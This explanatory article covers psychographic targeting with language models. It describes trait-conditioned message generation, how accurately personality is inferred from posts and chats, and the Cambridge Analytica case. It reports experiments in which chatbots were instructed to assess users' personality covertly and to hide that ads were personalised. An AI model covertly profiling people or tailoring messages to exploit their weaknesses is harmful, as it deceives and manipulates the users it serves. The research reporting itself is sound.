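# Psychographic targeting with language models: persuasion tailored to personality profiles

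## What is psychographic targeting, and what does a language model add to it?

Psychographic targeting means choosing or writing a persuasive message to suit the reader's personality. The word "psychographic" comes from marketing, where it has a broader sense. The University of Minnesota's textbook chapter *4.7 Audience Segments* counts motives, attitudes, personality and lifestyle as psychographic variables, and Monash University's dictionary entry *Psychographic Segmentation* adds beliefs and opinions. Regulators worry about the form based on personality, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made the best-known attempt at it in the 2010s.

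Other kinds of targeting use facts that are easier to get. Demographic targeting uses age, sex or place of residence, and interest-based targeting uses what people read, buy or follow. Two 45-year-old women who live in the same street and visit the same gardening websites would get the same advertisement for tomato seeds under either method. A psychographic campaign might offer one of them a purple variety that nobody else in the street has grown, and remind the other that the old red one has always grown well.

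Microtargeting is a broader term for sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on any data about them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, uses the term for both demographic and psychological profiles. For example, a party that writes to retired teachers about their pensions is microtargeting, but it isn't using their personalities to do so.

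### The Big Five

Psychologists most often describe personality by five traits, known as the Big Five. According to Noba's textbook chapter *Personality Traits*, the list grew out of almost 18,000 English words for describing people, which Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected in 1936 on the theory that any important difference between people will have a word for it. Many of the words overlap. For example, people who call themselves friendly also tend to call themselves sociable. Researchers eventually used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which descriptions go together, to reduce the words to five dimensions.

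| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Low scorers tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, untraditional | down-to-earth, narrower in their interests |
| Conscientiousness | organised, hardworking, punctual | spontaneous, careless, lax |
| Extraversion | talkative, active, fun-loving | quiet, sober, aloof |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, forgiving, helpful | quick to assert their rights, irritable, uncooperative |
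| Neuroticism | worried, insecure, easily upset | calm, hardy, secure |

The five personality traits are scales, not types. A person's score on one does little to predict their scores on the others, so a description needs all five. Most people score near the middle of each scale. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the average, so a message written for very open or very conventional people will closely fit few readers. Noba also cautions that traits indicate how people behave on average, over many situations, and are often poor guides to what someone will do at a particular moment.

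A questionnaire measures the traits by asking people to describe themselves. The Mini-IPIP, a short one, has 20 statements, four for each trait, and the respondent rates each from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Suppose someone gives a 4 to "Have a vivid imagination", a 2 to "Am not interested in abstract ideas", a 1 to "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" and a 2 to "Do not have a good imagination". Agreeing with the last three statements indicates low openness, so the scorer subtracts those ratings from 6, giving 4, 5 and 4. The total is 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, which is very high by the published norms.

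The University of Texas' *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* measures the five traits with ten pairs of adjectives, such as "Reserved, quiet", each rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* is longer and also scores 15 narrower facets of the traits. Experimenters on language models have used versions of both to measure people, and have also included adjectives from the ten-item list in their instructions to the models.

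### From data to delivered message

To target people by personality, a campaign has to get data about them, infer a trait from the data, write a message that matches the trait, and deliver the message to the right reader.

There is plenty of data from which to infer personality traits. David Stillwell, of Cambridge Judge Business School, lists the websites people visit, the things they buy, the songs they play and the pages they follow on Facebook. Researchers collect this kind of data from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, and fit a statistical model that relates the data to their answers. They then use the model to infer the traits of people who have never taken the questionnaire. The accuracy of these inferences varies with the data, and a wrong one sends someone the message meant for the opposite sort of reader.

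Tailored messages can reach people through an advertising platform, an email list or a chatbot. Delivering them does not always require a personality score for each person. An advertiser who knows that a certain Facebook page appeals to extraverts can show the advertisement written for extraverts to everyone who has Liked that page, using the Like both to infer personality and to select the audience.

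For a long time, writing the messages was the slow part of psychographic targeting. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, point out that computers had already taken over inferring personality, but people still had to write every matched message. High and low versions for one trait make two texts, while covering every combination of high and low on all five traits takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. A campaign with ten advertisements would therefore need 320 texts, and somebody would have to check that each suited its readers.

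A language model removes most of that work. It produces text by estimating which words are likely to follow those in its instructions, or prompt. In trait-conditioned generation, the prompt includes a description of the reader, which changes those estimates. Matz and colleagues used a one-line prompt: "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". For introverts, they changed the description to "reserved and quiet". They also softened some of the adjectives, using "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome", for example.

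Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, gave their models more information. They began each prompt with a definition of openness, which said that high scorers seek new experiences and examine themselves, while low scorers are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional. They then instructed the model to rephrase an advertisement to appeal to people high (or low) in openness, and ended with the original advertisement. A separate program checked each new text automatically by scoring it for openness.

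In a later study, *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) told GPT-4 to write as a senior advertising specialist and to keep the reader from noticing that the text was personalised. In two of their three experiments, they also fixed the product's main features in the prompt and let only the style vary. This precaution is sensible because a model may otherwise write about the battery for one reader and self-expression for another, and the experimenter could not then tell whether readers responded to the style or to the facts.

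An invented example shows what comes out. A town library wants people to know that from October it will stay open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. For readers high in openness, a model might write:

> What would you explore with a free evening? From October the library stays open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Wander into a section you have never tried and see what you bring home.

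For readers low in openness:

> From October, the library you know will stay open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. You can come after dinner, take your usual seat and finish your book in peace.

The two versions give the same days, hours and starting month, and differ only in the reason for coming. A librarian could write both in ten minutes, but could not write 32 versions of every notice the library puts out, or a new one for each cardholder. A model can do that at almost no cost.

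Nothing in either notice is false or unkind, though neither reader learns that another version exists. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, from manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides, but they concede that there may be no clear boundary between the two. Tailoring to personality can be either. The library's notices give people reasons they might well endorse, whereas an advertisement for a worthless insurance policy would be manipulative if it were sent only to people high in neuroticism and written to feed their worries.

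### What the message is compared with

Experiments are needed to find out whether any of this persuades people. A good experiment assigns messages to participants at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the message they read. In the experiments by Matz, Simchon and Xu and their colleagues, participants' traits were measured with a questionnaire. The results therefore apply to campaigns that know their readers as well as a questionnaire does, and a campaign that infers traits should expect weaker effects.

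The measured effect of tailoring depends on what the tailored notice is compared with. Suppose the town asks residents, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they support paying for the library's evening hours. Average support is 60 among residents who read nothing, 62 among those who read the notice for the opposite personality, 65 among those who read a well-written notice for everybody, and 66 among those who read the notice for their own personality.

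The matched notice gains 6, 4 or 1 points depending on what it is compared with, and a press release could truthfully report any of these figures. The gain is 6 points over no message, which shows that the notice works, but an untailored notice gains nearly as much. The gain is 4 points over the mismatched notice, which shows that the fit between text and reader matters. It doesn't show that tailoring is worth doing, since part of the gap may arise because the wrong notice puts people off. The 1-point gain over the generic notice measures what tailoring adds, so it is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to collect personality data or forbid its collection.

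*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment that included all of these comparisons. It tailored messages to demographic and political facts such as age and party, not to personality, but the same design could be used for personality. Some of the 8,587 American participants read nothing. The others read an argument of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, for one of four policy positions. The model received true facts about the reader for one group, false facts for another, and no facts for a third, for which it was told to write the most persuasive case it could. That last instruction matters because tailoring will look effective when compared with a generic message that wasn't written to be persuasive.

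Many experiments on personality have a narrower design. In their first studies Matz and colleagues showed each participant two advertisements, one for each end of a trait, and asked which was more effective on an 11-point scale running from one to the other. If extraverts lean further towards the extraverted advertisement than introverts do, there is a matching effect. Simchon and colleagues instead calculated how badly each advertisement fitted each reader:

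mismatch = | z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness) |

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If a reader is one standard deviation above the average and sees an advertisement half a standard deviation below it, the mismatch is 1.5. The researchers then tested whether ratings fell as mismatch rose. For advertisements that a model had rewritten, they showed every participant either the high-openness or the low-openness version of each. Both designs can detect that fit matters, but neither includes an advertisement written for everyone.

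### What counts as being persuaded

The easiest outcome to collect is perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing readers rate a message. Simchon and colleagues measured it with six questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They argue that these ratings correlate with attitudes and intentions, and that clicks, the obvious alternative, suit shopping better than political ideas. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, still classes perceived persuasiveness as a proxy. A resident can find the library's notice well written and still think the evening hours are a waste of money.

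Attitude change is stronger evidence. Researchers measure it by asking for an opinion before and after the message, or by comparing readers with a group that saw no message. However, studies don't always use the term this way. Xu and colleagues report "attitude change", but they asked participants which of two messages made them feel more positive about the topic. They relied on readers' own accounts of a shift and did not measure their opinions beforehand.

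Most campaigns aim to produce a behaviour, such as a purchase, a donation or a vote. Behaviour is also the hardest outcome to observe, so researchers often measure stated intentions or the price participants say they would pay instead. Noels and colleagues warn that hypothetical intentions can predict real actions poorly. For the library, measuring behaviour would mean counting who turns up on Tuesday evening.

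### How to read the sizes

Recent experiments on political opinion mostly report effects in percentage points, meaning points on a scale from 0 to 100. The matched notice's 6-point advantage over no message is an average shift on this scale, and doesn't mean that 6 in 100 residents changed sides. Nearly everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot.

Studies that use other scales often report a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 20, the 4-point gap between matched and mismatched notices gives d = 4/20 = 0.2. The average resident in the matched group would then score higher than about 58% of the mismatched group, compared with 50% if matching had no effect.

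A correlation, r, describes how closely two measurements move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If residents' openness correlates at r = 0.2 with their liking for the adventurous notice, about 56 in 100 residents in the more open half of the town would also be in the half that likes the notice more, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. With two groups of equal size, an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so the two units are not interchangeable.

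Detecting small effects also takes large experiments. A researcher needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2 at the usual level of statistical significance. The library's 1-point advantage over the generic notice is a d of 0.05, which would take about 6,300 people in each group to detect.

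## How accurately can personality be inferred from what people write and do?

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personality from Facebook Likes, using data from more than 58,000 users. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they arranged the data in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,000 items. A cell held 1 if the person had Liked that item and 0 if not.

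They then compressed the grid with singular value decomposition, a technique that replaces thousands of columns with a few summary scores, in this case 100. Each summary score stands for Likes that tend to occur together, as hiking boots and national parks might. Finally, they looked for the weights that bring a sum of these scores as close as possible to the questionnaire results. In the simplest form:

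predicted trait = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀₀c₁₀₀

Here the c's are one person's summary scores and the b's are the weights.

A model with this many inputs can also fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers have to test it on people whose answers they did not use to build it. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used tenfold cross-validation. They fitted the model to nine tenths of the volunteers, predicted the traits of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone.

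Accuracy here means the correlation between predicted and measured traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for the 2013 study, depending on the trait. Youyou and colleagues reached an average of 0.56 with 86,220 volunteers.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

Many of the results for written text are close to 0.3. If predicted and measured scores both follow a bell curve, the chance that they fall on the same side of the average is

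½ + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.3, the arcsine is 0.305 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.097. The model therefore places about 60 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 for random guessing. If the library from the previous section used such a model to choose between its two notices for 10,000 residents, about 4,000 would get the wrong one.

A prediction that has a correlation of 0.3 with measured personality scores narrows down any one person's score only slightly. If the model places someone one standard deviation above the average, the best estimate of their measured score is only 0.3 standard deviations above it. The uncertainty around that estimate is √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 times what it would be without the prediction.

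A campaign can do better by writing only to people with extreme predictions:

| Correlation | On the right side of the average, everyone | Truly above average, among the tenth with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84% |

This selectivity excludes nine tenths of the campaign's audience. It can still suit an advertiser, who needs to be right more often than chance and loses little on each mistake. It is much less suitable for an employer, who has to judge a particular applicant.

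### Posts and reading matter

Writing reveals personality about as well as Likes did in 2013. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) gave a personality questionnaire to 1,105 members of fiction-writing communities on Reddit. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict scores from up to 100 comments per person, using four fifths of the group. For the remaining fifth, its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.26 (extraversion) and 0.39 (openness).

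The same researchers tried to infer personality from what people read. They used the first model to predict the traits of 10,050 other Reddit users, then trained a second model to reproduce those predictions from one story that each user had commented on favourably. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.19. Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, in *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, present this range alongside the 0.26 to 0.39 for writing, but the two aren't comparable, because the second model was tested against predicted traits. When the researchers tested it against the questionnaires of 939 people from the original group, the average correlation fell to 0.05, which means it would place about 52 people in 100 on the correct side of the average. Only the correlations for neuroticism and openness, at about 0.1 each, were distinguishable from zero. One story is very little evidence,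 though, and a platform that records everything its users open, and for how long, has far more.

All these models had to be trained on thousands of comments or Likes from people with known traits. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) skipped this training and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 1,000 Facebook users from 1 to 5 on each trait, based on each user's latest 200 status updates. Anyone with access to the posts could do the same with a short prompt. The ratings' average correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, about the same as for the specially trained Reddit model.

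Later models did no better in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025), which gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when averaged across both models and both years, the ratings correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at only 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, which had just two questions per trait. Its agreeableness score had a reliability of 0.32 by the usual measure, so even a perfect judge of agreeableness would correlate with the score at only √0.32 = 0.57.

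The two models' estimates agreed with each other (0.58 to 0.83) much better than with the participants. Both may reflect the same stereotype of how an extravert posts, so a campaign can't treat a second model's agreement as confirmation. A model's confidence scores aren't a reliable check either. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that when Piastra and Catellani had ChatGPT-4 estimate traits from written text, its confidence scores matched its accuracy poorly.

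### What people tell a chatbot

A chatbot can infer personality much more accurately when it asks questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4. They randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions, then had GPT-4 score the transcripts for personality.

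| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation with measured traits | On the right side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out the user's Big Five traits without letting them notice | 0.44 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

People whose chatbot covertly assessed their personality found the conversation as natural and pleasant as did people whose chatbot was only getting to know them. A company could therefore collect personality data this way without putting users off. By contrast, ordinary requests for help revealed very little about personality in 15 messages.

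In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to sort users into three classes on each personality trait. The model beat chance in several cases but not in all. They highlight the result for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. That gain is relative, so if the baseline were one in three, the model would be right 48% of the time.

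Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 60% for the same study. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users fell into each class. If 55% were in the middle one, a program that always answered "middle" would be 55% accurate.

Two other studies used speech and got conflicting results with untrained models. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better, and averaging the models' scores worked best. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini,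 a small model from August 2025, transcripts of 518 interviews averaging almost 3,000 words. Its best correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and most of the others were close to zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer set questions. Averaging over seven models may also have helped Wright's team.

The interview results changed considerably when Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the interviews. Its predictions for the remaining 104 or so people correlated at up to 0.72 with conscientiousness and at 0.63 with agreeableness. At a correlation of 0.72, the model would correctly classify 76 people in 100 as above or below average.

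It would be a mistake to expect this from a campaign, though.

The researchers tested on a single split of data that pooled firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after injury or trauma, students and other adults, with different interview questions for each group. A trained model could recognise a firefighter and guess the firefighters' average without detecting anything about the individual. The result for openness was slightly negative, and the result for extraversion fell from 0.39 to 0.17 between two training runs with identical settings.

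### Does a long memory help?

An assistant that stores past conversations can draw on many more than 15 messages. The 1,252 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, had about 160 conversations each.

More text of the same kind helps less and less, however. Peters and Matz found that accuracy for most traits came close to its maximum well before they had used all 200 status updates. The Italian study allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. If one year of posts gives a correlation of r₁ with the measured trait, and predictions from different years correlate with each other at ρ, then averaging k years gives

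r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Marengo and colleagues found a ρ of roughly 0.5. If one year gives a correlation of r₁ = 0.25, a second year raises it to 0.29, and adding more years could not raise it above 0.25/√0.5 ≈ 0.35.

A long history matters more because it is likely to include different kinds of conversation. Someone who mostly asks for recipes may one day ask how to make peace with a sister, and an assistant with a memory keeps that exchange. Stored histories should therefore allow more accurate inferences than the 0.12 from a short session with a helpful assistant. But the chatbot that reached 0.44 had no memory of its users and asked them about themselves.

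### Do computers know people better than their spouses do?

The popular claim that a computer can use 300 Facebook Likes to judge someone's personality better than their spouse can comes from a 2015 study by Youyou and colleagues. The study compared a model's predictions with questionnaire ratings from people who knew the participants. Live Science's *Are Computers Better Judges of Personality Than Friends?* reported that the model needed 150 Likes to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse, while the average user had about 227. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers worked, more cautiously said that only a spouse "rivalled" the computer.

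The model was only modestly more accurate than friends. Its ratings correlated with participants' scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. Those correlations correspond to correctly placing 69 and 66 people in 100 above or below average. Friends' accuracy also varies a great deal between studies. In Peters and Matz's study, friends of 68 of the Facebook users had answered a ten-question form, and their ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at an average of only 0.30, about the same as GPT-4's.

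In all these comparisons, accuracy means agreement with participants' descriptions of themselves. Researchers had trained the Likes model to predict those descriptions, whereas a husband who correctly judges his wife to be less tidy than she believes would score lower for it. The 2015 result therefore shows that a computer with enough Likes can predict people's self-descriptions very well, but not that it knows them better than those close to them do.

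People now make similar claims about language models. *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about the study by Wright and colleagues, says that AI can predict your personality at least as accurately as the people closest to you can. It later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The researchers compared their results with levels of agreement from earlier work instead.

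### Differences between traits and groups

On social media, extraversion and openness seem slightly easier to infer than the other traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that found average correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. These differences were too small to be statistically reliable. In the interviews, the trained GPT-4.1 mini did best on conscientiousness and agreeableness and failed on openness, so the order depends on the material and the method.

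Whether models infer personality more accurately for some groups than for others depends on how accuracy is measured. Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models rated women as much more agreeable than men, although the two groups' questionnaire scores differed only slightly. Yet the models ranked men against other men about as accurately as they ranked women against other women. A campaign that applied the same agreeableness cut-off to everyone would therefore classify too many men as disagreeable, but could largely avoid this by ranking men and women separately.

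GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 did not. In the chatbot experiment, Peters and colleagues found few differences by age, sex, race, education or income. They call that finding preliminary because they had to split the 566 participants into two broad groups for each comparison, which could have hidden differences within each group.

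## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it work?

Cambridge Analytica offered to predict American voters' personalities, partly from Facebook data, and to tailor political messages to them. Critics accused it of misusing people's data and manipulating their votes. There is strong evidence that it misused data, but the evidence that it influenced voters consists mostly of its own sales claims, and many campaign staff who dealt with it had a low opinion of its personality profiles.

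Cambridge Analytica was an offshoot of the SCL Group, a British company that had worked on elections and for military clients. According to a 2018 investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, SCL's Alexander Nix persuaded the hedge fund billionaire Robert Mercer, a major Republican donor, to invest a reported $15 million. They set up the firm in December 2013 with Nix as chief executive. Steve Bannon, who later ran Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, got a seat on the board.

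### How the firm got the data

SCL wanted to make commercial use of the finding by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel that Facebook Likes predict personality. Its employee Christopher Wylie first tried to acquire Stillwell's data. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan, then a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, told British MPs that Stillwell refused because he had promised his users to keep the data for academic work. Stillwell and Kosinski then offered to help with predictions for $500,000, which SCL thought was too much. Kogan ended up collecting the data and doing the modelling.

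Kogan already had a Facebook app, which was valuable because it could still collect data about its users' friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose this access, but it gave existing apps another year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes what followed in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Kogan founded a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with SCL on 4 June 2014 to supply personality scores for people in 11 US states. He then adapted the app for the project.

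Most of the app's users were paid survey participants, though it is usually remembered as a personality quiz. Kogan says that the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people in the summer of 2014, at three or four dollars each, and that SCL paid the total of about $800,000. He later turned the app into a free quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", and he says the data he gave SCL did not include the few hundred people who took it.

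During the survey, the app asked participants for access to their Facebook accounts, and half of them initially refused. According to the FTC, the firm and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download participants' names "or any other identifiable information". The app still collected their Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles. It also collected their friends' names, birth dates, locations and Likes, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings to prevent it.

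In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), closed a three-year investigation with a letter to Parliament that remains the best evidence on the firm's methods. The ICO reported that about 300,000 people had used the app. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about up to 87 million people worldwide, or nearly 300 for each user.

### From Likes to voter records

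Kogan trained a model on participants' survey answers and Likes, then used it to predict the traits of their friends, who had not taken the survey. He generally treated a score as reliable if the person had Liked at least 10 pages. That is far fewer than the 150 Likes that Youyou and colleagues' model needed to judge personality more accurately than a parent or sibling.

Global Science Research then looked for the same people in SCL's voter files by name, birth date and location. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million US voters. A matched record could include a voter's address and age, how often they voted, which party they probably favoured, and their predicted personality. In a second deal in early 2015, SCL paid £230,000 to cover the remaining 39 states and to learn whether people had Liked any of about 500 pages it had chosen.

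SCL used this data to calculate further scores, such as partisanship, and to find clusters of similar people that campaigns could target with ads. Much of this was ordinary microtargeting. For example, Liking the page "Re-elect President Obama in 2012", which the ICO mentions, reveals someone's politics without a personality test.

The ICO found little that was new in SCL's methods. SCL's data scientists mostly used free, widely available software to try different kinds of model, and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

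SCL claimed in its marketing to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The ICO listed some of the files SCL had in September 2015, including about 500 consumer facts on each of 160 million people and 3,000 on each of 100 million. With the voter, Facebook and personality data added, someone who appeared in every listed file would have about 4,100 data points. The list is incomplete, but no file on it covered more than 160 million people.

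### How good were the personality scores?

Kogan told MPs that the scores he supplied were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He did not define "right", but he must have meant something stricter than placing someone on the correct side of the average, since coin flips would do that on all five traits for about 3% of people. He may have used three categories, such as low, middle and high. A model that picked the correct category 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, would get all five traits right for about 1% of people (0.4⁵) and all five wrong for about 8% (0.6⁵), if its errors on different traits were unrelated.

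He also said that the scores were better than random guesses but worse than assuming that everybody is average. This sounds damning, but it could be true of a model about as accurate as those in later studies. If predictions vary as widely as people's real scores, their average squared error, in standard deviations, is

2 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two. Random guesses have an r of 0 and an error of 2. With r = 0.3 the error is 1.4, while assuming that everyone is average gives an error of 1. Yet predictions with r = 0.3 still sort people better than chance, whereas the assumption that everyone is average cannot distinguish between them at all. Kogan's comparison therefore doesn't rule out that a campaign could have used the scores to choose an audience.

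By then, both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had reason to play down his work. Cambridge Analytica had advertised the accuracy of its tools, but in 2018 it described its results from Kogan's data as "just above random guessing", according to MIT Technology Review.

### What the campaigns got

Nix's companies had trouble with American clients from the start. In the 2013 race for governor of Virginia, a conservative group paid SCL $100,000 for a list of suburban women who usually voted Democratic but might be persuaded to vote Republican. Canvassers who visited the women found that they were already committed Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Was Cambridge Analytica a digital Svengali or snake-oil salesman?* (2018) reports that another client in that race, the Market Research Foundation, judged the psychographic targeting a failure. Nix later published a 65-page paper presenting it as a success,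 and the foundation sent other Republicans a memo disputing his claims.

The best-documented use of the personality profiles was in Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. For the Iowa caucus of February 2016, the firm divided Cruz's potential supporters into "timid traditionalists", "stoic traditionalists", "temperamental" people and "relaxed leaders". Mother Jones obtained memos explaining how to present Cruz's promise to abolish the federal tax agency to each type. For timid traditionalists, the campaign was to say that abolition would restore order, with a picture of a family enjoying a quiet moment. For temperamental voters, the memos suggested showing a young man throwing away his tax return and setting off on his motorbike.

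Cruz won Iowa, and Nix took credit, saying that Cruz had been in single digits before the firm became involved. But Cruz was already polling at 28% on 1 December 2015, when the campaign began using the profiles, and he moved between 23% and 32% until the vote. It's impossible to tell from those polls whether the profiles raised his support by a point or two or lowered it, because nobody compared similar voters who did and didn't get the tailored messages. The campaign stopped using the profiles after the first four states. Its staff complained that the firm would not explain how it had derived the four types, and had left the voter database out of date for seven months.

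The Trump campaign hired Cambridge Analytica in June 2016. CNN (2018) reported that several aides and consultants objected, some of them because they thought the profiling was flawed. Trump's digital director, Brad Parscale, said that $5 million of the $5.9 million the campaign paid the firm went to television advertising. In a television interview, he said of psychographics, "I just don't think it works."

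Nix gave a different account to an undercover reporter from Britain's Channel 4: "We did all the research, all the data, all the analytics, all the targeting." Campaign Legal Center's *Newly Published Cambridge Analytica Documents Show Unlawful Support for Trump in 2016* describes an internal report from February 2017 in which the firm took credit for more than 5,000 advertising campaigns. The firm said its persuasion advertisements coincided with a 3% average rise in Trump's favourability, and that other advertisements had increased the number of voters submitting absentee ballots by 2%.

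Even if those figures are right, they are about advertising in general. To show that personality profiles helped, Cambridge Analytica would have had to compare ads matched to personality with good generic ones, and there is no sign that it did. In BuzzFeed News's *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About*, a former campaign staffer said the firm became "very hesitant" whenever the campaign wanted to test anything psychographic. According to two people present, the firm's head of product, Matt Oczkowski, told a conference after the election that it had not used psychographic profiles for Trump.

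Fortune (2018) pointed out that Cambridge Analytica executives had also admitted this to the New York Times more than a year before the scandal. Their admission is more convincing than most of what people said about the firm later, because at the time the firm was still advertising its part in Trump's victory and had good reason to credit its best-known product.

The firm's client list doesn't show that its product worked either. An early employee told Mother Jones, "It was the Mercers that made people work with us", and candidates who wanted the family's money had good reason to hire its company. Some insiders praised the firm's data scientists. BuzzFeed News reported, for example, that they helped the Trump campaign identify a group of younger, more rural supporters. But that is conventional voter analysis, which doesn't require knowing anyone's personality.

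### Exposure and penalties

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that the Cruz campaign was using unauthorised Facebook data. Facebook demanded that Kogan and SCL delete it, and in April 2017 Nix certified in writing that SCL had done so. The ICO found that staff had run searches and scripts to delete the data but were unsure how well these had worked. A former Cruz staffer told Mother Jones that he could still use the data well after the Guardian's report.

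The story became a worldwide scandal on 17 March 2018, when the Observer and the New York Times published Wylie's account. Channel 4 then broadcast its undercover recordings, in which Nix also talked about entrapping politicians. The firm suspended him on 20 March. ICO officers searched its London offices three days later, and the firm filed for bankruptcy in May.

| Who | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Facebook | £500,000 fine from the ICO, paid in November 2019 |
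| Facebook | $5 billion settlement with the FTC, July 2019 |
| Cambridge Analytica | FTC order of December 2019 against misleading people about privacy |
| SCL Elections | £18,000 fine for ignoring an ICO order to give an American professor his data |
| Nix and Kogan | FTC settlements requiring them to destroy the data |
| Nix | Seven-year disqualification as a UK company director |
| Meta, Facebook's owner | $25 billion, ordered by a New Mexico court in October 2026 |

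The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica imposed no fine. According to DisputeSoft's summary, the firm had to protect or delete the personal information it had collected. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest the allegations in the FTC's complaint, so the FTC could treat them as fact. The details were therefore tested less thoroughly than they would have been at a trial. But the ICO examined seized computers and independently confirmed the main points about how the app collected data and how SCL used it.

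Kogan argued that the app's terms of service allowed his company to sell the data. But the ICO said in its interim report, *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), that users had not given sufficiently informed consent, particularly for their friends' data. Facebook's policy also prohibited commercial use of the data, although its default settings let the app collect it.

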